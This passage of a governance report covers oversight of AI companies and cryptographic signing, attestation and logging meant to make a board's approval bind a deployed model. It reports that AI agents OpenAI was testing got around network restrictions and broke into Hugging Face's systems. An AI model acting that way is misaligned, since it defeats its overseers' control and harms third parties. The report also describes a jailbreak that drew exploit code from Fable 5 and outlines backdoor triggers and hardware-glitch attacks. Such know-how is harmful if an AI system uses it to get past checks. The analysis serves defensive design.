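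The board could choose who ran OpenAI but could not make anyone work for that person. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company and supplied its computers, had no seat on the board, but it offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, including the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Many employees also had money at stake. Investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead without Altman.

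Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's models, so it could have hired OpenAI's staff and continued their work on its own machines, leaving the board in legal control of a company with almost no engineers.

The old board also explained very little about why it fired Altman, which left employees and journalists with no specific charge to weigh against his popularity. WilmerHale, a law firm that the new board hired, reported in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The firm attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over product safety. The new board owed its seats to the deal that brought Altman back, so the firm's finding doesn't settle who was right.

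### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI restructured in October 2025, after long negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can order the company to hold back a model even if the company's own risk rules would allow its release. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

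Formally, this is more power than most regulators have. But nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would mostly be supervising themselves. OpenAI promised Delaware that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, would not sit on the company's board.

The Foundation's wealth also depends on the company's value. At the restructuring it held about 26 per cent of the shares, then worth some $130 billion. If holding back a model cut the company's value by 5 per cent, the Foundation would lose about $6.5 billion that it could otherwise give away.

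Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that nobody should rely on a power to stop a system until someone has used that power or tested it in front of independent observers. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether a committee approves each release for good reason or because it wouldn't dare refuse.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a trust part of the power over its board. The trustees are paid for their time but hold no equity in the company, Quartz (2026) reports. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes five trustees with one-year terms. The company's board chose the first five, and the trustees elect their successors. They now do this "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company's January 2026 announcement of a new trustee.

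| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses new members | The trustees, in consultation with the company | The Foundation's own directors |
| Power over the company's board | Elects and removes a majority | Appoints and removes everyone |
| Financial stake | None for the trustees | About 26 per cent in October 2025 |
| Who can change the arrangement | The trustees together with the board or stockholders, or a large enough majority of stockholders alone | The Foundation and the company, within their commitments to two states |

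Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Under its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust keeps its power over a majority of the directors, and a company owned by the seven founders gets 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Amazon and Google mainly hold shares without votes, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). If the founders cannot reach a majority, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The founders lose their special votes once their company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

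Investors therefore have little chance of voting out the directors. But Microsoft influenced OpenAI in 2023 without a vote, through money, computers and job offers. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic had signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion, more than four times as much, in the eleven months to August. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with equipment, offers loans to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of the shares.

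The trust's one-year terms are a weakness because they give trustees who want to stay a reason to please their colleagues every year. By contrast, Ben Bernanke, who joined the trust in July 2026, had a 14-year term on the Federal Reserve's board when he chaired it. Turnover is another weakness. By October 2026, the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was the only one of the five 2023 trustees still serving, and one seat was empty.

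Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose comparison of US health and gun regulators came up earlier, became a trustee in January 2026. Later that year he agreed to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to a notice on the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Nothing suggests that he favoured the company while he was a trustee. But other trustees now know that such jobs exist, and a cooling-off period would remove the temptation to favour the company in the hope of getting one.

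The trust can also lose its majority when its board seats are vacant. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, writes that in early October the trust had filled only three of its four seats on the seven-member board. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie.

The agreement that governs the trust is not public. An earlier critique on the same website, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, warned that such an agreement could easily leave trustees without practical power even if its drafters meant well. Anthropic has disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority rises as the trust gains power. The company described this as a safety valve for an experiment. That is a reasonable precaution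 in a new institution, but outsiders can't judge how secure the trustees are without knowing the exact threshold.

### The defence department's contract

In early 2026 Anthropic was supplying Claude to the US defence department on terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 27 February to allow use of the models for any lawful purpose. He threatened to label it a "supply chain risk", or to compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, and pointed out that the threats were contradictory because the first implied Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

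On the day of the deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label, which Congress had created for suppliers whose products an adversary might use to sabotage government systems. Hegseth relied on two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

Anthropic sued in March. Judge Rita Lin, in California, soon blocked the measures, finding that they probably violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered a separate challenge. On 27 August the California court ruled in a final judgment that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

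Anthropic kept its two limits, but the department could turn to another supplier. On the night of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department's classified networks and said the agreement contained similar limits. A customer can often avoid one supplier's safeguards by switching to another. A police force could do the same if it used its search system only under a contract. A statute requiring every search to go through that system would prevent this, as long as the legislature didn't amend or repeal it.

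### The export order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. The same day it released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the ban covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

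Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker public models could do the same. Anthropic and the government dispute what happened before the letter. An official accuses the company of dismissing the government's concerns in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic says officials gave no details and asked it to withdraw the model within 90 minutes.

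Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for a particular export and requires no public notice or consultation. Just Security called the breadth of this letter unprecedented, since such letters usually concern specific foreign buyers. Lawfare considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face, unlike the one behind the supply-chain label.

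Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by users from countries including Russia and China, but applied it to all foreigners. US law does treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But a person who questions Fable receives only answers, not the weights or the source code. The government could reply that someone with enough answers can train a rival model to imitate Fable. However, the export rules exempt finished software from this provision even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out its source code. A legal technology firm sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, leaving the question open.

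Anthropic had meanwhile negotiated with the government, promising it early access to important new models and their safeguards, as well as staff and computing power for joint research. It also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but flags harmless programming requests more often. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

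The filter was an update that a company made to a running system under government pressure. The procedure had almost none of the protections that apply when a government overrides a central bank. The British Treasury's orders to the Bank of England lapse unless Parliament approves them, but the Fable letter needed no vote, took effect at once and stayed secret until Bloomberg published it four days later. Ten days earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), Trump had signed an order for government vetting of new models, which was supposed to be voluntary.

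Power over the board could not have helped Anthropic's trustees keep Fable running that evening. Amazon had negligible voting power but affected the model far more by reporting a flaw.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around network restrictions and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published its report in late August.

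On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI first said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", in a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). On 9 October the company called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not disclose what the information was.

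*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) describes the account the researchers gave in online posts and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor, and according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

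Both accounts could be partly true. A company may have a real confidentiality rule and enforce it more strictly when the information embarrasses it. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether that happened here, because OpenAI wrote the rule, investigated the alleged breach, ruled on it and imposed the penalty. By contrast, Lisa Cook at the Federal Reserve could ask a judge to keep her in office while she contested the charge against her.

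A California law has protected some AI safety staff from retaliation since January 2026. It covers reports of catastrophic risk made to the state attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to deal with the problem. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR among the recipients.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Anthropic announced in its October post *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had such access, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

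In its November post *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four AI testing and research organisations as assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Bank examiners work for a government agency that can give the bank orders, and the bank cannot remove them. METR's staff can inspect and warn, but they have no legal power to stop a release. No statute requires either company to keep its assessors, so a company that ended the arrangement would damage its reputation and face whatever consequences the contract provides. Meta's Oversight Board at least has money in a trust that Meta can't take back. Amodei has proposed a law requiring AI laboratories to have evaluators inside them.

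A company can easily justify redacting a report on its model's weaknesses, since the details could help someone steal or misuse the model. But this power is easy to abuse because the company decides what counts as confidential. An independent reader with security clearance could settle disputes over redactions within a few days. Publication delays also need a limit, because a warning about a new model loses most of its value if it appears after the release.

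The number of overseers also matters. Even the roughly 65 examiners at JPMorgan missed its traders' breaches. Six people at Anthropic will depend heavily on employees to tell them where to look, and employees at OpenAI have just seen a colleague lose his job, which he says was because of his dealings with METR.

### Carry-over to an operating body

An operating body's board would be weak if the supplier could hire the body's engineers and run a copy of its system without the body. The paid one-year ban on joining a supplier would slow the hiring, and the contract should give the supplier no right to run the body's version. Staff without shares would have less to lose from an unpopular decision than OpenAI's employees had in 2023.

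The staff should keep some power, because if a government captured the board, engineers who threatened to resign might be the last obstacle to a "national security" exemption. The body needs enough trained deputies to keep the approved system running through a walkout, but a harmful update should still require the cooperation of people who can refuse. OpenAI's silence in 2023 suggests that the board should also be required to publish its reasons on the day it dismisses anyone senior, omitting only details that would endanger the system.

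An engineer should never be dismissed for talking to official assessors, even for telling them too much. The body could require the assessors to keep the information secret, and bring a separate case before the tribunal if anyone passed it on.

This report earlier advised recruiting some reviewers from abroad, but an order like the Fable order could lock them out overnight, along with any foreign engineers who hold keys. Each of them should therefore have a deputy who is a citizen. The body should also keep an older approved model ready to run. Anthropic's customers could fall back on Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover, although Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned them to check their other obligations before switching. For the police search system, the equivalent check would be to run the usual set of unlawful test requests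 on the older model in advance.

This evidence comes from two companies and a handful of disputes, most less than a year old. Anthropic's trust has not yet had a public fight with the company's management, perhaps because the two agree or because the trustees are cautious. The companies are more vulnerable to pressure than a public body in some ways and less in others. They need customers and investors, and they chose their first overseers themselves. But Anthropic could refuse the defence department's terms and lose the business, whereas a public body that checks police searches can't give up its only customer. Anthropic could also afford months of litigation against the government, while a public body would need that money guaranteed in its budget before its first dispute.

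## Making a board's decision bind the running system

When the Federal Reserve's committee votes to raise interest rates, staff at the New York Fed carry out the decision, and commercial banks adjust because they know who has the authority to decide. If a rogue employee posted a false rate on the website, traders would call and the committee would soon disown it. An AI system has no such safeguard. Its servers run whatever files are on them, so anyone who can edit those files can overrule even a unanimous board without telling anyone.

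### The change to Grok's instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gives its chatbot Grok a prompt, a set of written instructions, before each question it answers on the social network X. At about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt, and Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement printed by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and admitted that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes.

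xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts so the public could see every change, add checks to stop employees from editing a prompt without review, and have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name the person or explain how they had avoided the review. In February an xAI engineering lead had already blamed a rogue employee for an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, according to aggregoctt's *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*.

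Publishing a prompt is useful only if outsiders can tell that it is the one in use. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine AI providers, including xAI, and found that none published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model answering questions was the one described in its safety report. Users noticed the Grok change quickly because the answers were so strange. A "national security" exemption in the police search system would be harder to notice because the approvals it produced would look ordinary.

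The remedies also protect xAI's managers from their staff, but they leave the public unprotected from the managers, who can still order any change they like. An operating body needs checks that also bind its director and board chair.

### Proposal, training and testing

Suppose parliament creates a new court, and the police search system has to start recognising its warrants. An engineer at the operating body drafts the update. Instead of proposing it, she could edit the live instructions directly, as someone did at xAI, and only a check on the servers would stop her. She could also hide a second change inside the proposed update. Abraham and Bucknall point out that most current rules cover only a model's weights, although providers can also change a system's behaviour through prompts, filters and the routing of requests.

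The body should therefore treat the weights, instructions, tools, filters and routing rules as one bundle, and list every difference from the version in use. It should also publish the bundle's hash, a short code calculated from its files. Changing one character in any file produces a completely different hash.

If the update involves training, the developer's staff could slip in examples that teach the model to approve any request containing a certain phrase, and a handful may be enough. One safeguard is a signed record of the data and settings, which *AIBoMGen* (2026) produces automatically. But its prototype uses a single key held by the platform, so whoever controls that key could sign a false record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a stronger check, in which a data centre that both sides trust repeats parts of the training and compares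 the results.

Ordinary software has a better safeguard, the reproducible build. Several people independently turn the same source code into a finished program, and if the hashes of the results match, nobody has tampered with the program along the way. This has not worked for AI training because computers round their sums. With four significant digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 1000, but 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 1001. Different chips add numbers in different orders, so after billions of sums they produce different weights. In April 2026, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* concluded that no independent party could recompute a trained model and detect tampering by comparing hashes.

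Five months later, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, released a model that outsiders can check in this way. They made every machine add numbers in the same order and published the data, the code and a hash for every training step. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches exactly, and many volunteers together could check the whole run. The model has only 1.6 billion weights, and training took about five times as long as with standard software. An operating body might accept that slowdown for an update, which usually needs far less training than a new model, but the model being updated would still be unaudited.

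The developer could also give the testers one bundle and deliver another. To prevent this, the testers should calculate and sign the hash of the bundle they tested, and the servers should reject any bundle without their signatures. The hosting company Replicate already identifies each model version by its hash, according to Abraham and Bucknall, so an evaluator can later confirm that a version is the one they tested.

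### Approval and signing

After the tests, the board votes. If a secretary records the result and an engineer acts on the record, either could act against the board's decision. It is safer for each member to vote by digitally signing the bundle's hash with a private key that the member keeps. The servers hold the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them.

The servers then count the signatures. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how to do this when updating the rules built into AI chips. The device calculates the hash of the update and checks each signature against a list of n authorised signers. It ignores duplicate signatures and those from anyone not on the list, and accepts the update once it has counted k valid ones. Engineers call this a threshold scheme. *Governable AI* (2025), which proposes the same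 method for an AI system's rules, compares it to a parliamentary majority.

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested such a counter on simulated decisions, with 1,000 attempts in each scenario. It rejected every attempt with too few signatures, a forged signature or the same key used twice. The code therefore worked, but a thief with enough real keys would still have passed. The extra checking takes little time. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) considers requiring the manufacturer, the customer and a regulator all to approve software for robots. It found that checking three signatures took about two and a half times as long as checking one. Some schemes merge the signatures into one to save space, but a public body should keep them separate so that a court can see who approved what.

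The list of signers needs protection too. Petrie and Aarne note that an update can change who approves later updates. Five members could sign a harmless-looking change that lowered the threshold to one, after which one person could install anything. Changing the list or the thresholds should be harder than changing the system.

### The key ceremonies for the internet's root

The internet's domain-name system, which turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use, has had a master signing key under shared control since 2010. The key belongs to the system's top level, the root, and lets computers check that the system's answers are genuine. Anyone who controlled it could help send people to false websites.

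ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates domain names, keeps the key in tamper-resistant hardware at two sites, in Virginia and California. Each site has seven outside officers. Ondřej Filip describes four ceremonies a year, which alternate between the sites and are all recorded on video. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of the seven officers to insert their smartcards before the hardware will sign anything, and to stay while it is active. The officers cannot work for ICANN, its affiliate that runs the ceremonies, or Verisign, the company that holds a second key for the root's day-to-day entries.

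ICANN's staff control the building and the hardware but need the officers' cards to operate it. The cards stay on the premises in deposit boxes whose keys the officers hold. The policy publishes the PIN, 11223344, which is the same for every card, so the protection comes from divided custody. According to CircleID (2023), staff start a laptop from a read-only disc, and the laptop displays details of the keys it is about to sign. If ICANN loses the hardware, five of seven other outsiders can combine their shares of a recovery key.

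The arrangement has been reliable but slow. ICANN planned to replace the master key in 2021, but the key-holders could not travel during the pandemic, according to a timeline from nog.fi. It abandoned a key made in 2023 because the hardware was nearing the end of its life. The replacement, made in 2024, was due to take over on 11 October 2026. In April 2020, IANA changed its policy so that staff could prepare signatures further in advance if future ceremonies were in doubt.

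An operating body could copy most of this for its updates, with members signing in person and on camera so that threats against them are harder to hide. It would have to meet more often than four times a year if it updated the system every four weeks. Pausing the system could not wait for members to travel, so they would need a second key that they could use from home. The officers at a root ceremony also have a much easier job, because they approve a short list of keys that fits on a screen, while the operating body would be approving a few hundred billion weights that nobody can read.

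### Installation and monitoring

Engineers with server passwords could still install a different bundle. A start-up program can keep it from running by checking the files before loading them. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a working system that checks the weights and settings against fixed hashes and does not start the model if they don't match. In a process called attestation, the processor also produces a signed report of the software it has started, which outsiders can check remotely.

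Hashes and signatures alone would not stop someone from reinstalling an old version with a known loophole, because the old signatures remain valid. Each bundle therefore needs a number, and the servers should reject any bundle numbered lower than the last. To return to an earlier version, the board can sign it again under a new number.

An engineer could also leave a repair uninstalled. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each version should expire after a few months unless the approvers extend it. They warn that some approvers could secretly extend an old version after everyone had agreed on a new one. Numbering all signatures in one sequence would prevent this. Expiry also lets approvers shut the system down by refusing to extend a version, so an extension should need fewer signatures than a change.

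Somebody could change the settings that control how the running system chooses its answers without touching the weights. According to *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026), outside testing generally cannot trace such a change to its cause. The paper proposes attesting to these settings as well as the weights, and recording every change in a signed log.

Such a log should be public and append-only, so people can add entries but cannot alter or delete old ones unnoticed. Each new entry changes a master hash that depends on all earlier entries. If someone removes an entry from March, the master hash no longer matches the copies of it that courts and journalists saved in April. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) notes that this works only if outsiders keep those copies. Checking that an entry is present in a log of a million entries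 takes only about 20 hashes.

Apple built a log of this kind into Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise that its devices will send data only to servers that can prove they are running publicly listed software. But Apple still holds the signing key, and flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* argues that without a reproducible build, nobody outside the company can confirm that the published source code matches what runs. An operating body would need both the log and a build that outsiders can reproduce.

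Auditors can also test individual answers. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a provider publishes its model's hash and keeps a record of each calculation, about a kilobyte per word or part of a word. An auditor picks answers at random and checks that the published model produced them. In the police system, this would reveal if someone had sent certain requests to another model.

### What five signatures do not prove

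A signature proves who approved an update, but not that the update is sound. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) makes the same point about recording models on public ledgers, and adds that there is no generally effective method for finding a hidden trigger, even with full access to the weights. Repeating the training would reveal whether the developer had used undisclosed data, but it would miss a trigger that came from disclosed data nobody recognised as harmful.

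The board's votes are therefore only as reliable as the tests. Requiring five of the seven members to sign protects against four corrupt members, but not against one corrupt tester whose report all seven believe. Requiring separate signatures from two test teams with different employers would make that fraud much harder.

Approval of one version also gives no assurance about the next. Training the model to recognise the new court's warrants might make it more likely to accept badly scanned ones from every other court. An unchanged model may behave differently once it has a new tool. The testers should therefore repeat the whole set of unlawful requests for every bundle, however small the change, and add some that the developer has never seen.

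### A seven-member body under attack

This design combines these checks with the rules proposed earlier. Seven board members serve single seven-year terms that end a year apart. The government appoints two, the senior courts two, the opposition two and the legal profession one. Members have signing keys and engineers have server passwords, but neither group has both.

| Action | Who must sign | Further conditions |
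|---|---|---|
| Change any part of the bundle | Five members and both test teams | The body publishes the hash 14 days before installation |
| Pause the system | Two members with different appointers | The pause lasts one day unless four members extend it; no member may start another within 30 days |
| Keep the current version running | Four members | Every six months |
| Add a new member's key | The senior court's registry | Only for an open seat; no more than two in any 12 months |
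| Change these rules | Six members and the senior court | 90 days' notice |

The pause takes two signatures instead of the three votes suggested earlier, because an intruder can do lasting damage in an evening and two people are easier to reach at night. In return, it lasts one day instead of three. The pause also lets the body drop the two-vote security fix, which was the easiest way to disguise an exemption as a repair. If testers find a dangerous flaw, members can pause the system while five of them consider the fix and judges check searches by hand.

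A hostile government that has filled its two seats has only the 5.8 per cent chance calculated earlier of getting a "national security" exemption signed, assuming that each of the other members has a 20 per cent chance of giving in. If it gained control of every appointing authority, it could fill seats as they opened, but starting with no allies on the board, it would need about five years to fill five seats. Driving members out would be faster, but the limit on new keys would still hold it to two seats a year. Replacing five members would therefore take at least two years, which is probably long enough for an election or a court case.

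The design is much weaker against obstruction. Three refusals block any update, so the government, which already has two members, needs only one more to stop a repair and has a 67 per cent chance of finding one. It has the same chance of getting a needless one-day pause. Without the rule about different appointers, its two members alone could pause the system for a day every 30 days. With two more members, it could also let the current version expire. None of this would authorise an unlawful search, as long as judges take over and police can make only as many requests as the judges can examine. But an unrepaired system could keep approving searches through a loophole the police had discovered.

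A government can order a hosting company to switch off its machines. Using a second host slows this attack, but one order can reach both hosts if they are in the same country. If both shut down, the searches go to the judges.

An order to run an altered copy should fail, because phone companies and banks would release records only for approvals signed with a particular key. A server could obtain that key only by proving, through attestation, that it was running the bundle in the public log. The host could still run the altered copy, but phone companies and banks would not accept its approvals. This works only if the law forbids phone companies to accept any other kind of request, and a government willing to coerce a host might coerce the companies too.

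The host also has physical control of the machines. Petrie and Aarne describe how an attacker can disturb a chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks a signature, which makes some chips accept unsigned software. Tamper-evident seals and surprise inspections would make such an attack riskier to attempt, and owning the machines would be better still. Attestation also depends on keys that belong to the chip maker, another company that a government could give orders to.

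An engineer with server access who edited the instructions, as someone did at xAI, would change the bundle's hash. The start-up program would then refuse to load the changed bundle, and the server could not obtain the key for signing approvals. Reinstalling an older version would fail because its version number would be too low. Deleting the log entry would not help, because outsiders would have copies.

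She might try to alter the model in memory after the start-up check. Some processors encrypt memory so that even an administrator cannot read or change it, but researchers have repeatedly broken such protections. Random audits might catch her, but only after the system had approved some searches. She might also try to copy the weights. The encryption and the two-person rule for sensitive actions would slow her down, but nobody could undo a successful theft.

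She would do better to act before the signing. If she could plant a trigger by adding a few examples to the training data, and both test teams missed it, five honest members would sign the bundle. Every server would then accept the bundle, and the public log would record a valid approval.
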